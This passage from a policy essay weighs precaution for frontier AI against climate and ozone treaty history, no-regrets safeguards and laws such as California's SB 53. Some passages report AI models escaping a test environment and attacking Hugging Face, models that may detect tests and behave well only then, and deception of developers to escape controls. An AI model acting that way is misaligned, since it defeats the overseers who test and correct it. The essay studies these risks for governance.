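4. Restricting powerful models to a few companies is hard to enforce and makes everyone depend on those few.
5. So governments should prepare to absorb and repair damage, and should not try to keep the technology scarce.

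They recommend better defences against ordinary attacks, more expertise inside government and protection for whistleblowers, among other measures. They think defenders should act where the harm would happen. Email filters stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, but a model drafting a polite letter has no way to detect whether the recipient is a customer or a victim.

Their third premise is very strong, and a government should probably accept it whatever it thinks of the others. The Hugging Face incident also partly supports their argument, since people noticed the intrusion and regained control, and the damage was limited.

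The first premise is the weak point. Hospitals and banks may adopt AI slowly, but attackers don't need to retrain staff or wait for a regulator's approval, and several groups were using frontier models within a few years. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so before anyone outside OpenAI had adopted them. Slow adoption doesn't protect against damage that starts inside the laboratory. Resilience also depends on enough people and institutions surviving to make repairs, so it works well for fraud, fairly well for attacks on power grids, and not at all for extinction.

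Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the extinction scenario is speculative and that measures against it, such as concentrating AI in a few hands, would do real harm. This is a serious argument against licensing systems that shut out newcomers. It doesn't apply to requiring a few large developers to isolate their test models or report incidents, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour gathering more evidence of the kind incident reports provide. Much of what they call resilience also counts as precaution under Principle 15, because governments would be paying for protection before anyone had proved how serious the harm would be.

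### The form that survives

Strict precaution does not survive Sunstein's objection, and maximin fails when safeguards are unreliable. A tighter version of the Principle 15 rule avoids both problems:

> When credible evidence points to serious or irreversible damage, a government may not postpone a safeguard because the science is incomplete. This applies only if the safeguard's cost is in proportion to the threat, no cheaper measure would work as well, and equally good evidence does not show the safeguard to be just as dangerous.

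The evidence requirement answers Manson's objection, and the first proviso comes from Steel. The other two provisos spell out what "cost-effective" must mean to keep a large enough imagined disaster from justifying an expense of any size. Sunstein could probably accept all of it, since his 2010 "prudent" principle also considers unproven risks and weighs the costs of precautions and the risks they create.

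The rule applies to solvents and reactors as well as to AI models. A minister can still refuse a safeguard by showing that it probably won't work or that a rival would gain too much from it, but the evidence must meet the standard the minister demands from those who fear the technology. When a safeguard is cheap and likely to work and the possible damage is unacceptable, Gardiner's principle gives a positive reason to adopt it. The rule gives no such reason at present for a long halt in frontier AI development, because the benefits forgone could be large and a halt in one country could make matters worse.

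## Where does the comparison with climate change fail?

Much of the recent law on delay comes from climate change, and people who want early action on AI often argue from it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by Druzin and colleagues, borrows the small island states' plea not to wait for proof. The comparison looks weak beside today's climate science, which leaves no serious doubt that people are warming the planet. A fairer comparison is with the situation around 1990, when governments had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty before anyone had clearly observed human-caused warming.

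### Climate policy before the proof

Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Several hundred scientists from 25 countries helped prepare and review the scientific part of its first assessment, according to the IPCC's *Climate change* (1990). They were certain that people were adding greenhouse gases to the air and that this would warm the Earth's surface, but not that this warming had begun. The planet had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C in a century, which roughly matched the models, but natural variation could have caused the same warming. The scientists did not expect to detect the human effect unequivocally for a decade or more.

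Earlier doubts extended even to whether the world would warm or cool. Hecht and Tirpak, two American environmental officials, recall in their history *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* that many people in the 1970s expected cooling. Participants at a Brown University conference concluded that the present warm period between ice ages was about to end, and several wrote to President Nixon about it. In 1979 the first World Climate Conference declared "serious concern" that human activity might change the climate and called for international research. A treaty followed 13 years later.

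The small island states pressed hardest for speed. Their spokesman, who made the plea that Druzin and colleagues quote, was Robert van Lierop, an American civil rights lawyer whom Vanuatu had recruited as its UN ambassador (Gabbatiss, 2023, *The Carbon Brief Interview*). In June 1991, the island states called for immediate action based on the precautionary principle in their draft outline (AOSIS, 1991, *The 1991 Proposal on Elements for a Framework Convention on Climate Change*). By December they wanted developed countries to hold their carbon dioxide emissions at 1990 levels by 1995 (AOSIS, 1991, *Creating the Framework Convention on Climate Change*).

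The United States rejected any binding targets in the climate treaty, largely because of what economists expected them to cost, and Hecht and Tirpak say the European countries gave way reluctantly. The final text contained only a loose aim for developed countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. More than 140 states took part in the negotiations, which lasted under 17 months by the United Nations' account, and 154 states signed the treaty at Rio in June 1992.

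Governments made a climate treaty about a danger that nobody had yet detected, so a government that refuses even to discuss AI until there is proof is demanding more evidence than the climate negotiators did. But the treaty mostly provided for national reports, research and money for poorer countries. The first binding cuts came in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which took effect only in 2005. The precedent therefore supports early institutions for AI much better than early and expensive limits.

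### Mechanism and measurement

In 1990 scientists agreed on how the harm would come about. Laboratory work in the nineteenth century had shown that carbon dioxide absorbs heat that the Earth gives off, so more of it should warm the surface. They disagreed about how much warming there would be, how soon and where.

The mechanism of AI misuse is at least as clear as that of climate change. For example, someone could use a model to find a way into a hospital's computers. But for a permanent loss of control, experts disagree about the mechanism itself, including whether AI systems will ever pursue goals of their own. That risk is better compared with climate change as it was understood in 1979, when there was a reasoned theory and serious concern but little agreement on the size of the problem. The parallel isn't exact, because AI agents have already escaped a test environment once, while nobody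 in 1979 could attribute any observed warming to people. Still, the disagreement about the mechanism weakens the case for costly early measures against loss of control, but not the case for measures against misuse.

Climate policy also had something to measure. The chemist David Keeling recorded about 315 parts per million of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in the late 1950s, and the figure was about 335 by the end of the 1970s. Any country that distrusted Keeling could set up its own station. Governments later added a temperature goal, and the ICJ now treats 1.5°C as the primary one. The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C. People now emit about 42 billion tonnes a year, including emissions from cleared forests, so a year at that rate adds

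42 × 0.45 / 1,000 ≈ 0.02°C.

Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause. AI researchers can measure computing power, test scores and the length of the tasks that models complete, but no accepted formula converts any of these into an amount of danger. Governments therefore have no equivalent of the 1.5°C target and can't calculate how much a year's delay would add to the risk. This weakens the case for a numerical ceiling on AI development, because any figure would be close to arbitrary. It matters much less for rules about conduct, such as a duty to isolate models during tests, because those rules don't depend on measuring the total danger.

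Climate scientists could say roughly when better evidence would arrive. In 1990 they expected to need a decade or more to detect greenhouse warming, and in 2001 the IPCC judged that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the recent warming. The AI field has no such schedule. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the best models' score on one set of doctoral-level science questions rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to around 95 per cent, so the test now barely distinguishes strong models. AI researchers have to keep replacing their tests, whereas Keeling could measure carbon dioxide with the same method for decades.

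The comparative lawyer Claudia Amodio argues in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* that environmental law treats uncertainty as permanent and as a reason to act, while digital regulation follows the technology and treats uncertainty as a temporary problem that more data will solve. That seems right about the laws, but the uncertainty itself seems to follow almost the opposite pattern. Doubt about the cause of global warming did pass, roughly when expected, while doubt about AI returns with each new generation of models. If so, a government learns less by waiting on AI than it did by waiting on climate, which strengthens the case for acting early.

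### Slow harm and sudden harm

Warming is gradual, so people can see some of the damage and adjust before the worst of it. An AI disaster might strike with little damage beforehand. An engineered virus could spread for weeks before doctors recognised it, and people might not notice that they could no longer correct an AI system until it was too late. A timely warning is therefore less likely than it was for climate change, which strengthens the case for early safeguards.

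Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the emissions of 1992 still warm the planet and no later policy can make up for them cheaply. A model that stays on its developer's servers has no such lasting effect, a difference that supporters of early action tend to miss. If a government knew which model would be the first dangerous one, a safeguard adopted the day before its training began would work as well as one adopted ten years earlier. Nobody knows which model that will be, so early action on closed models is valuable mostly as insurance against misjudging the date, whereas early climate action is valuable even when everyone knows the dates. This argument fails completely for models whose weights are public.

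Frontier AI also changes much faster than the climate problem, which would remain much the same even if negotiators took a decade over a protocol. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, after 17 months, the length of the climate negotiations, leading systems could complete tasks 5 to 19 times longer than at the start.

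The speed of AI development makes it more dangerous to wait for a complete scientific assessment, but it also means that a detailed rule may be obsolete before it takes effect. Speed therefore strengthens the case for acting early through reporting duties and rules that officials can revise quickly. It does little to support a statute full of technical thresholds, which would have suited coal-fired power stations quite well because their technology changed more slowly.

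### Who has to act, and what would work

Almost everyone emits carbon dioxide, but frontier AI comes from a few companies. In 2025 the United States held about 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, and China held 15 per cent. The UN panel adds that a single company has 80 per cent or more of the world market at several steps of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, TSMC in Taiwan produces the leading chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs those used for AI. Two governments could therefore set rules for nearly all frontier development, which would be impossible for emissions.

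This strengthens the case for acting early, and the advantage probably won't last. Chinese companies have published the weights of strong models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and developers in France and the United Arab Emirates have also released open models. According to the UN panel, developers have almost no means of preventing misuse once the weights are public. A safeguard that a handful of companies can put in place this year may later have to reach thousands of people running their own copies.

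The concentration of AI development in a few large companies also has drawbacks. The largest cloud companies' capital spending is projected to reach 770 billion dollars in 2026, up from roughly 150 billion in 2023, and companies that spend on that scale can lobby effectively. They also hold most of the evidence about AI risks. Government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share, whereas oil companies never controlled temperature measurements.

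Climate policy's greatest advantage over AI policy is a known remedy. In 1990 it was well known that burning less coal would mean less carbon dioxide, and the IPCC could calculate that holding its concentration steady would take an immediate cut in emissions of more than 60 per cent. For AI, the UN panel says that reliable methods of keeping control over highly autonomous systems are lacking. It rates closed models as the easiest to protect from misuse, but still calls their developers' ability to do so "currently insufficient". This weakens the case for any safeguard whose effect nobody has shown, because Principle 15 covers only cost-effective measures, but it strengthens the case for funding research on safeguards now. The surest remedy is not to build a particular model, which has a known effect on the risk from that model but shares the drawbacks of a halt.

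Countries are rivals in climate policy too, but mostly over trade. A country that cuts emissions faster than its neighbours may lose some steelworks. A government that slows its AI developers may fear falling behind in intelligence gathering or weapons, which worries ministers much more. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), which covers about six weeks of diplomacy, suggests that relations between the two leading AI powers are not improving. Rivalry weakens the case for one country to adopt an expensive safeguard alone, and makes a joint rule both more useful and harder to agree.

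Rivals have agreed to limits before. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile launchers in 1972, largely because each could count the other's from satellites. Carbon dioxide emissions are also fairly easy to check, since officials can work them out from the fuel a country burns.

AI is easier to monitor than greenhouse gas emissions in some ways and much harder in others. Very few factories make the chips, and large data centres need so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But a count of chips doesn't show what ran on them, and a list of the largest *known* supercomputers leaves out any secret ones. Inspectors would also have to find out whether safeguards work, when models may behave well because they detect the test. These problems weaken the case for an early treaty that depends on trust, such as a worldwide halt, more than the case for a national law, because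 domestic inspectors can enter the laboratory. Governments that want to track chips should start soon, because they will later have to find any chips sold without a record.

### What a scientific panel adds

The ICJ could be firm about climate change because it did not have to decide the science. In its 2025 opinion, the court treated the IPCC's reports as the "best available science" on the causes, nature and consequences of climate change. Courts have struggled without such reports, as the judges did in the tuna dispute, even though that case concerned only one species of fish.

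A court hearing a case about frontier AI would face conflicting expert evidence. It could hardly find that generally recognised science makes a permanent loss of control highly probable, so the ICJ's most demanding standard of care would not apply. The "plausible indications" test would still be available because it doesn't require consensus. But without an agreed scientific account, judges would probably leave more to the government's discretion, and a government that had investigated the danger would usually win.

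The UN's scientific panel on AI is the obvious candidate to supply that account. Its members come from every region, including the United States and China, and its task is to record both agreement and disagreement among scientists. But it is much smaller than the IPCC was even in 1990. Fudan University's generally admiring *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes that the members had only a few months between their first meeting and the panel's report, and lists Germany, Japan, Spain and one private foundation as donors. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, which makes it a poor fit for a technology that governments are competing over.

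The two bodies also relate to governments differently. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so a state that later disputes them in court is disputing words it accepted. The AI experts serve in a personal capacity, and their report binds no government and represents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse on every point. Line-by-line approval would give the findings more authority, but the IPCC takes five years or more over each full assessment, and a report on AI that took that long would be out of date. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the AI experts plan an annual report, with shorter briefs in between, and the next report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

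The UN panel may not need the IPCC's authority to matter legally. To show that there are plausible indications of a danger, a claimant needs only a credible body's finding that the danger has some support, even if experts disagree on how likely it is. The panel has already made findings of this kind, including that AI systems sometimes violate their instructions. UN News' *'The science is here'* (2026) reports that when the panel published its report, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said "we can no longer say we did not know". Guterres was making a political point, but a lawyer would argue roughly the same against a government that had ignored the report.

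### The rule's own record

The climate convention has included the Principle 15 rule, in its softer "should" form, since 1992. If uncertainty had been the main obstacle to cutting emissions, emissions should have fallen as the uncertainty shrank. The table lists the IPCC's successive judgements alongside rounded figures for the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement in the same years.

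| Year | The IPCC's judgement on human influence | Emissions, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Unequivocal detection unlikely for a decade or more | 23 |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible influence | 23 |
| 2001 | Likely the main cause of recent warming (more than 66 per cent) | 26 |
| 2007 | Very likely (more than 90 per cent) | 31 |
| 2013 | Extremely likely (more than 95 per cent) | 35 |
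| 2021 | Unequivocal | 37 |

By 2025 annual carbon dioxide emissions were about 38 billion tonnes, around two-thirds higher than when states signed the UN climate convention. About half of that rise came after 2007, the year the IPCC judged it more than 90 per cent likely that humans had caused most of the recent warming. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air has passed 420 parts per million.

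The United States missed even the modest early goal of returning its greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, which President Clinton had promised in 1993. Emissions ended up about 14 per cent above that level. By 1995, Hecht and Tirpak had already reported that Canada expected to miss the goal and that Japan projected carbon dioxide emissions 3.1 per cent above it.

Some governments did use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, which Principle 15 forbids. In a March 2001 letter opposing the Kyoto Protocol and compulsory emissions cuts at power stations, President George W. Bush cited "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge". The United States faced no consequences for this. But Bush objected at least as much to the cost and to the exemption of countries such as China and India. The Senate had raised the same two objections in 1997, by 95 votes to none, and Principle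 15 does not rule out either of them.

Such objections were so strong for an economic reason. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs 40 dollars and saves the world 100 dollars of damage. A country that would suffer 5 per cent of the damage pays 40 dollars and avoids only 5 dollars of damage to itself. Neither perfect science nor a rule about uncertainty would change that calculation. The country needs some assurance that others will cut emissions too, and the convention provided very little.

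The climate convention gave the world national inventories of emissions and a yearly meeting, and emissions might have risen faster without it. The European Union's emissions are now more than a third below their 1990 level. But the convention's rule against using scientific uncertainty to justify delay did not specify who should cut emissions, by how much or by when, and set no penalty for failing to do so. A similar rule in an AI treaty would presumably do no better by itself.

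Frontier AI may suffer less from the problem of the 40 dollars and the 5. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers create three-quarters of a 1 per cent risk of human extinction, and that a safeguard would halve their share. At the 10 million dollars per life that American agencies use, the gain to 340 million Americans alone is

0.01 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 340 million × 10 million ≈ 12.8 trillion dollars.

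Even at a hundredth of that risk, the figure is about 128 billion dollars, more than most safeguards would cost. A country that creates most of a danger and would be destroyed by it has good reason to act without waiting for others. This calculation assumes that the safeguard works and does not hand the lead to a careless rival, and it does not show that the risk is real. It also applies only to governments that host the developers. Other governments can do little except press the host governments to act.

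### The ozone treaties

Precaution's one great success in international environmental law came before Rio. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, eleven years after chemists first suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. The convention set up joint research and a general duty to protect the layer but did not limit CFCs. In September 1987 governments added the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s, and in 1990 they changed the target to elimination. Use of the listed chemicals has since fallen by about 99 per cent, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

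Governments did not wait for settled science before limiting CFCs. The predicted damage had been shrinking. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone, but by 1984 it had lowered the figure to between 2 and 4 per cent. Then, two months after the Vienna Convention was signed, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent, which no model had predicted. When governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol's limits, researchers had still not firmly established that CFCs were the cause. A government that had waited for the estimates to converge would have relied on a wrong figure.

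The amended preamble of the Montreal Protocol refers to "precautionary measures" (Parliament of Australia, *Selected Statements of the Precautionary Principle/Approach*, 1999). IISD's *The Precautionary Principle* reports that some people therefore credit precaution as the basis for early legal action on both ozone and climate. But if the ozone and climate treaties both contain the idea, and CFCs nearly vanished while carbon dioxide emissions rose by two-thirds, then something other than precaution explains the different results.

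Hecht and Tirpak emphasise that the histories of the ozone and climate treaties were alike up to the signing, with uncertain science, hostile companies and quarrelling officials in both. They also record that in the climate talks the United States wanted a framework like the Vienna Convention, while the Europeans wanted targets and dates like those in the Montreal Protocol. The United States got its way, and no full climate equivalent of the Montreal Protocol followed.

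Ozone was also an easier problem. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply, but CFCs brought in only a small part of its revenue. Spray cans could use other propellants straight away. Substitutes for the CFCs in refrigerators were not ready in 1987, partly because DuPont had shelved its research around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it only once a treaty looked probable. American officials estimated that the treaty would cost their country about 21 billion dollars and save it more than 3 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. They estimated that cutting CFCs would still save it more than 1 trillion if no other country did so, so the United States did not have to rely on others to keep their promises.

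The negotiators then made it costly to stay out of the treaty. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that refused to join, and from 1990 richer members paid poorer ones to switch. Monitoring worked too. In 2018 scientists noticed that one banned CFC was disappearing from the air more slowly than it should, and others traced much of the rise in emissions to eastern China, where the government cracked down.

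Like CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, frontier AI has few producers, and its supply chain has even tighter bottlenecks. A government that controls chip exports could also keep chips from countries that reject the rules, much as members of the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. But frontier AI would be harder to regulate in other ways. Frontier models are the main business of several of the companies that make them, and those companies' governments see the models, unlike CFCs, as a source of national power. An illegal training run also can't be detected by sampling the air, as illegal CFC emissions can.

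General-purpose AI also has no full substitute, although narrower systems could supply some of its benefits. AlphaFold, which does nothing but predict protein shapes, has covered more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results, according to the UN panel. A government that restricted general-purpose models could leave such tools alone. But no narrow tool replaces a general assistant that can both write software and read contracts.

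How well the comparison with climate change holds depends on what governments require. Requiring developers to isolate test models or report accidents is closer to protecting the ozone layer. Customers would get nearly the same product, as they did when manufacturers changed the propellant in spray cans. A long halt would be more like giving up fossil fuels, and could be harder, because a country can buy solar panels to replace coal but may have no substitute for frontier AI.

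The Vienna Convention set no limits on CFCs, but it gave governments a forum, a research programme and a plan to negotiate before the ozone hole was reported. They agreed on binding limits 30 months after adopting the Convention, which is very fast for a treaty. At the present rate of progress, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete would grow at least 19-fold in 30 months.

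## Which safeguards are worth having even if the danger proves small?

Climate negotiators argued for years about how much to spend on a danger that nobody had yet measured. Governments can avoid part of that argument over AI by starting with no-regrets measures, whose other benefits cover their cost. American officials brought the idea into climate policy around 1990, but it mostly served as a reason to do less. It can be more useful for AI if governments treat these measures as a minimum.

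### Where the idea comes from

In 1991 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that the country could cut or offset its greenhouse gas emissions by 10 to 40 per cent at low cost or at a saving, mainly by wasting less energy. The first Bush administration built its climate policy on that premise. The Environmental Protection Agency's Green Lights programme, for example, encouraged companies to install efficient lighting, and those that joined could expect lower electricity bills whatever carbon dioxide turned out to do to the climate. According to Hecht and Tirpak, "no regrets" was one of the three principles the United States took into the treaty talks, and it reflected the scientific uncertainty.

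Parker and Blodgett (2008), in *U.S. Global Climate Change Policy*, a report for Congress, record that the Bush administration's 1992 climate plan mostly listed programmes that already existed or that Congress had just authorised. Officials expected these to limit emissions growth from 1990 to 2000 to 1.4–6 per cent, compared with 13 per cent without them. Emissions actually grew by 14.3 per cent, although the Clinton administration had added more programmes of the same kind. It blamed the shortfall on unexpected economic growth and on Congress for not fully funding the programmes. Emissions might have grown faster without these programmes, but cheap measures alone did not control them.

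The IPCC's 1995 *Summary for Policymakers* on the economics of climate change gives the usual definition of no-regrets measures. These are measures whose benefits, such as lower energy bills and cleaner local air, "equal or exceed their cost to society", not counting any benefit to the climate.

This is easy to add to the earlier calculation. Let *B* be the side benefits of a safeguard. As before, *C* is its cost, *p* the probability of the damage, *D* its size and *r* the share that the safeguard would prevent. The safeguard is worth having if

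*B* + *p* × *r* × *D* > *C*.

If *B* is larger than *C*, the safeguard is worth having even when *p* is zero, so nobody has to settle the science first. Side benefits also help when they cover only part of the cost. The river filter cost 1 million and was worth having if *p* was above 2 per cent. If it also saves 600,000 by keeping oil out of the town's drinking water, the danger has to justify only the remaining 400,000, and the filter is worth having if *p* is above 0.8 per cent.

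### A minimum or a maximum

Some people have used the no-regrets test to argue that governments have no reason to put off measures that pay for themselves, while others have used it to argue that governments need do nothing more than that until the science is settled.

The Bush administration limited its climate policy to research and measures it could defend on other grounds. Parker and Blodgett infer that officials thought the uncertainties too great to justify more. At first, the administration had taken a different view. In declassified State Department papers from early 1989, presented in Wampler's *U.S. Climate Change Policy in the 1980s* (2015), officials accepted that more research was necessary but wrote, "We simply cannot wait". The administration retreated from this position as business opposition grew.

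In 1990 The Christian Science Monitor's *Too Cool on Warming* called the United States the "odd man out" and criticized its officials as inconsistent, because they had backed tough measures against acid rain and ozone loss, where scientists also disagreed. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, later defended the ceiling. It expected Clinton's goal of returning emissions to their 1990 level to be costly, and preferred no-regrets measures because their benefits would exceed their costs whether or not the climate changed.

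The ceiling is hard to reconcile with Principle 15. A government that adopts only measures with *B* above *C* is treating *p* as zero, and if its reason is that scientists have not yet agreed on *p*, it is using uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Defenders of the ceiling can reply that they also objected to the cost, which Principle 15 allows. But they would then have to compare the cost with the damage a measure might prevent, and the ceiling leaves that damage out. The IPCC concluded in 1995 that the risk of damage, people's aversion to risk and the precautionary principle were all reasons to go beyond no regrets.

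No-regrets reasoning is a policy test with no legal force of its own. The phrase "no regrets" appears in neither Principle 15 nor the climate convention's version of the rule. The term "cost-effective" does cover measures that pay for themselves, on any reading. But it does not limit governments to such measures, since even the cheapest way of reaching a goal can be expensive.

Legally, the test mainly removes excuses for delay. Principle 15 leaves room for delay on economic grounds, but a government that refuses a measure with no net cost can hardly claim those grounds. It would also struggle to show that it had used the means reasonably available to it, as due diligence requires. In *Third Leg of the Tripod*, Trouwborst adds that a precaution must be effective, meaning likely to produce the desired result. So a measure that pays for itself but does nothing about the feared danger isn't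 a precaution, though it may be good policy.

### Do free gains exist?

Many economists doubt that large savings go unclaimed, arguing that most homeowners would already have installed better insulation if it paid for itself. The IPCC reported agreement in 1995 that energy efficiency could improve by 10 to 30 per cent over two or three decades at no net cost, but estimates of the cost of larger emissions cuts depended heavily on method. Engineers who added up the savings from individual technologies found plenty, while economists who modelled the whole economy often assumed that it was already efficient, so any cut would cost something.

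According to *No Regrets Options*, a passage in the IPCC's 2001 assessment, free gains can exist only if some market or institution is working badly, for instance because buyers lack information. Governments also need a policy that corrects the failure at a cost lower than the benefits.

Policies that seem worth having even if the danger proves small can disappoint. In *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2015) studied an American programme that insulates and repairs the homes of poor families. The work cost about twice what it saved in energy, and the models had predicted roughly 2.5 times the actual savings. Even with the wider benefits to society included, the average return was about minus 9.5 per cent a year. A government should therefore check whether a safeguard that is supposed to pay for itself does so, and drop it if it doesn't.

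There is a good explanation for why AI companies don't already report accidents, other than that reporting isn't worth the trouble. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that preparing for failures benefits many people a little, while the cost falls on the few companies that slow down or keep staff in reserve. Each company therefore does too little.

Liability can also discourage companies from investigating and recording risks. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies about engineers who put safety concerns in emails, which an opposing lawyer may later show to a jury. A company that investigates its own product thoroughly can end up worse off in court than one that never looked. If every developer has to keep the same records, being candid puts a company at less of a disadvantage.

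### Seven safeguards

In this test, "the danger" means a catastrophe caused by AI. Ordinary fraud, break-ins and software faults will exist even if that danger proves small, so protection against them counts as a side benefit. The costs below are rough judgements because hardly anyone has measured them.

| Safeguard | Likely cost | Benefit if the danger is small | Evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
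| Stronger defences against cyberattack | Large in total, but spread over many organisations | Fewer ordinary break-ins | A record of attacks, but little about models |
| Incident reporting | A few staff, some legal exposure | Other companies can fix the same fault | Failures in real use |
| Published safety frameworks | Small for companies that already have one | Customers can hold a company to its promises | What companies plan to do |
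| Whistleblower protection | Very small | Exposes ordinary lawbreaking | What companies would rather not publish |
| Outside testing | Fees, staff time and perhaps a later release | Finds ordinary faults | Independent results, as good as the tests |
| Security of model weights | Moderate against criminals, very high against states | Protects an expensive asset | Attempted thefts |
| Government testing capacity | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Officials buy and regulate AI more competently | Comparable results over many models |

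Stronger defences against cyberattack are the easiest safeguard to justify if the danger from AI proves small. Criminals attack hospitals and banks every day, so the benefit does not depend on any forecast about AI. Poor security is also a familiar market failure, because a company that neglects it endangers its customers and suppliers as well as itself. Screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA is similarly useful, since it would hinder an attacker who had learned everything from textbooks rather than from AI.

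Incident reporting costs little and produces the evidence that governments most lack. The usual model is aviation, where American pilots have been able to report near-misses to a confidential NASA system since 1976, with some protection from penalties. Airlines learn from these reports about mistakes that caused no deaths. Reports on AI would be worth having for the same reason, even if the worst incident were an AI billing agent deleting a customer's records. They would also make a timely warning more likely, and the case for waiting depends on getting one.

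A published safety framework sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Many large developers already have one, so a duty to publish adds little to their work but also changes little. The duty is mostly valuable because it binds companies that would otherwise publish nothing or quietly abandon what they had published. A framework is weak evidence about danger because it describes what a developer intends to do.

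Whistleblower protection is the least burdensome of the seven safeguards. It requires almost nothing of a company that treats its staff decently, though a few complaints will be mistaken or malicious. It may let the public hear from the only person outside management who knows that a test went badly.

Outside testing is more expensive. Testers need pay, computing power and deep access to the model, and a company may have to delay a release. If a new model would bring in an extra 1 billion dollars a year, a two-week delay costs the company about 38 million. Testers would find some ordinary faults, but probably not enough to make up for that loss. Short tests that run alongside the developer's own work are much more likely to be worth having even if the danger proves small.

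Companies already have a reason to protect model weights, because they are expensive to train and a thief would get them for free. Basic protection, such as limiting how many employees can copy the files, is worth having even if the danger proves small. Keeping out the best state-backed hackers would need much stricter measures that slow down daily research, and these are justified only if the danger is large. None of these measures help with models whose weights the developer publishes.

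Britain started what became its AI Security Institute in 2023 with 100 million pounds, a small sum beside what developers spend. A government that can test models itself does not have to rely on a company's claims, whether it is buying software for its tax office or writing a law. Casper and colleagues defend regulating models according to their training computation partly because it may be the only workable substitute until agencies can evaluate models well. Better testing could make such rules less burdensome by letting officials exempt harmless models.

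Developers can limit an AI agent to the permissions its task needs, log what it does and make sure that people can stop it. These simple precautions might well increase sales, because doubts about reliability and security already put businesses off using agents.

Casper and colleagues propose 15 such policies for gathering evidence, including most of those above, and compare them to nutrition labels rather than bans on ingredients. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine in full and five in part, while the United States and Britain each had only a government institute. No country fully required independent risk assessments.

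### What the law requires so far

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Smaller developers of equally large models face lighter requirements. Both groups must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who work on these risks when they report serious dangers. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

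Compliance probably costs the covered companies little. If a developer needed ten extra staff at 400,000 dollars each, which seems generous for writing reports, it would spend 4 million dollars. That is 0.8 per cent of revenue for a company just above the threshold, and less than 0.01 per cent for one with revenue of 50 billion dollars.

Parts of SB 53 are too narrow to produce much evidence. Its definition of an incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke the behaviour. The Hugging Face break-in, the most informative accident so far, injured nobody and began in a test, so it is doubtful that OpenAI would have had to report it. Excluding such accidents saves companies a little paperwork but loses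 a lot of evidence.

There is little public record yet of how the law works. The state keeps individual incident reports confidential, and its first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. But outsiders can already check companies against their published frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it. The group could not have made the accusation if the framework had been private.

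New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul had legislators bring it close to California's law, so companies don't have to write two sets of documents. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, a shorter deadline than California's, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines can reach 3 million dollars for repeated violations.

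The EU requires more of developers, who must evaluate and secure their models as well as report incidents. These duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Companies that signed the code of practice promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The Hugging Face break-in would fit that category better than California's definition, although the Act might not cover a model still being tested.

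American federal law may override the state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a single national standard. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stands unless Congress or a court sets it aside. Companies have a fair complaint about following 50 different laws, since each extra law adds costs but not much evidence. A federal law with the same reporting duties would answer that complaint. Overriding the state laws without replacing them would save little money and lose the evidence.

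### Safeguards that fail the test

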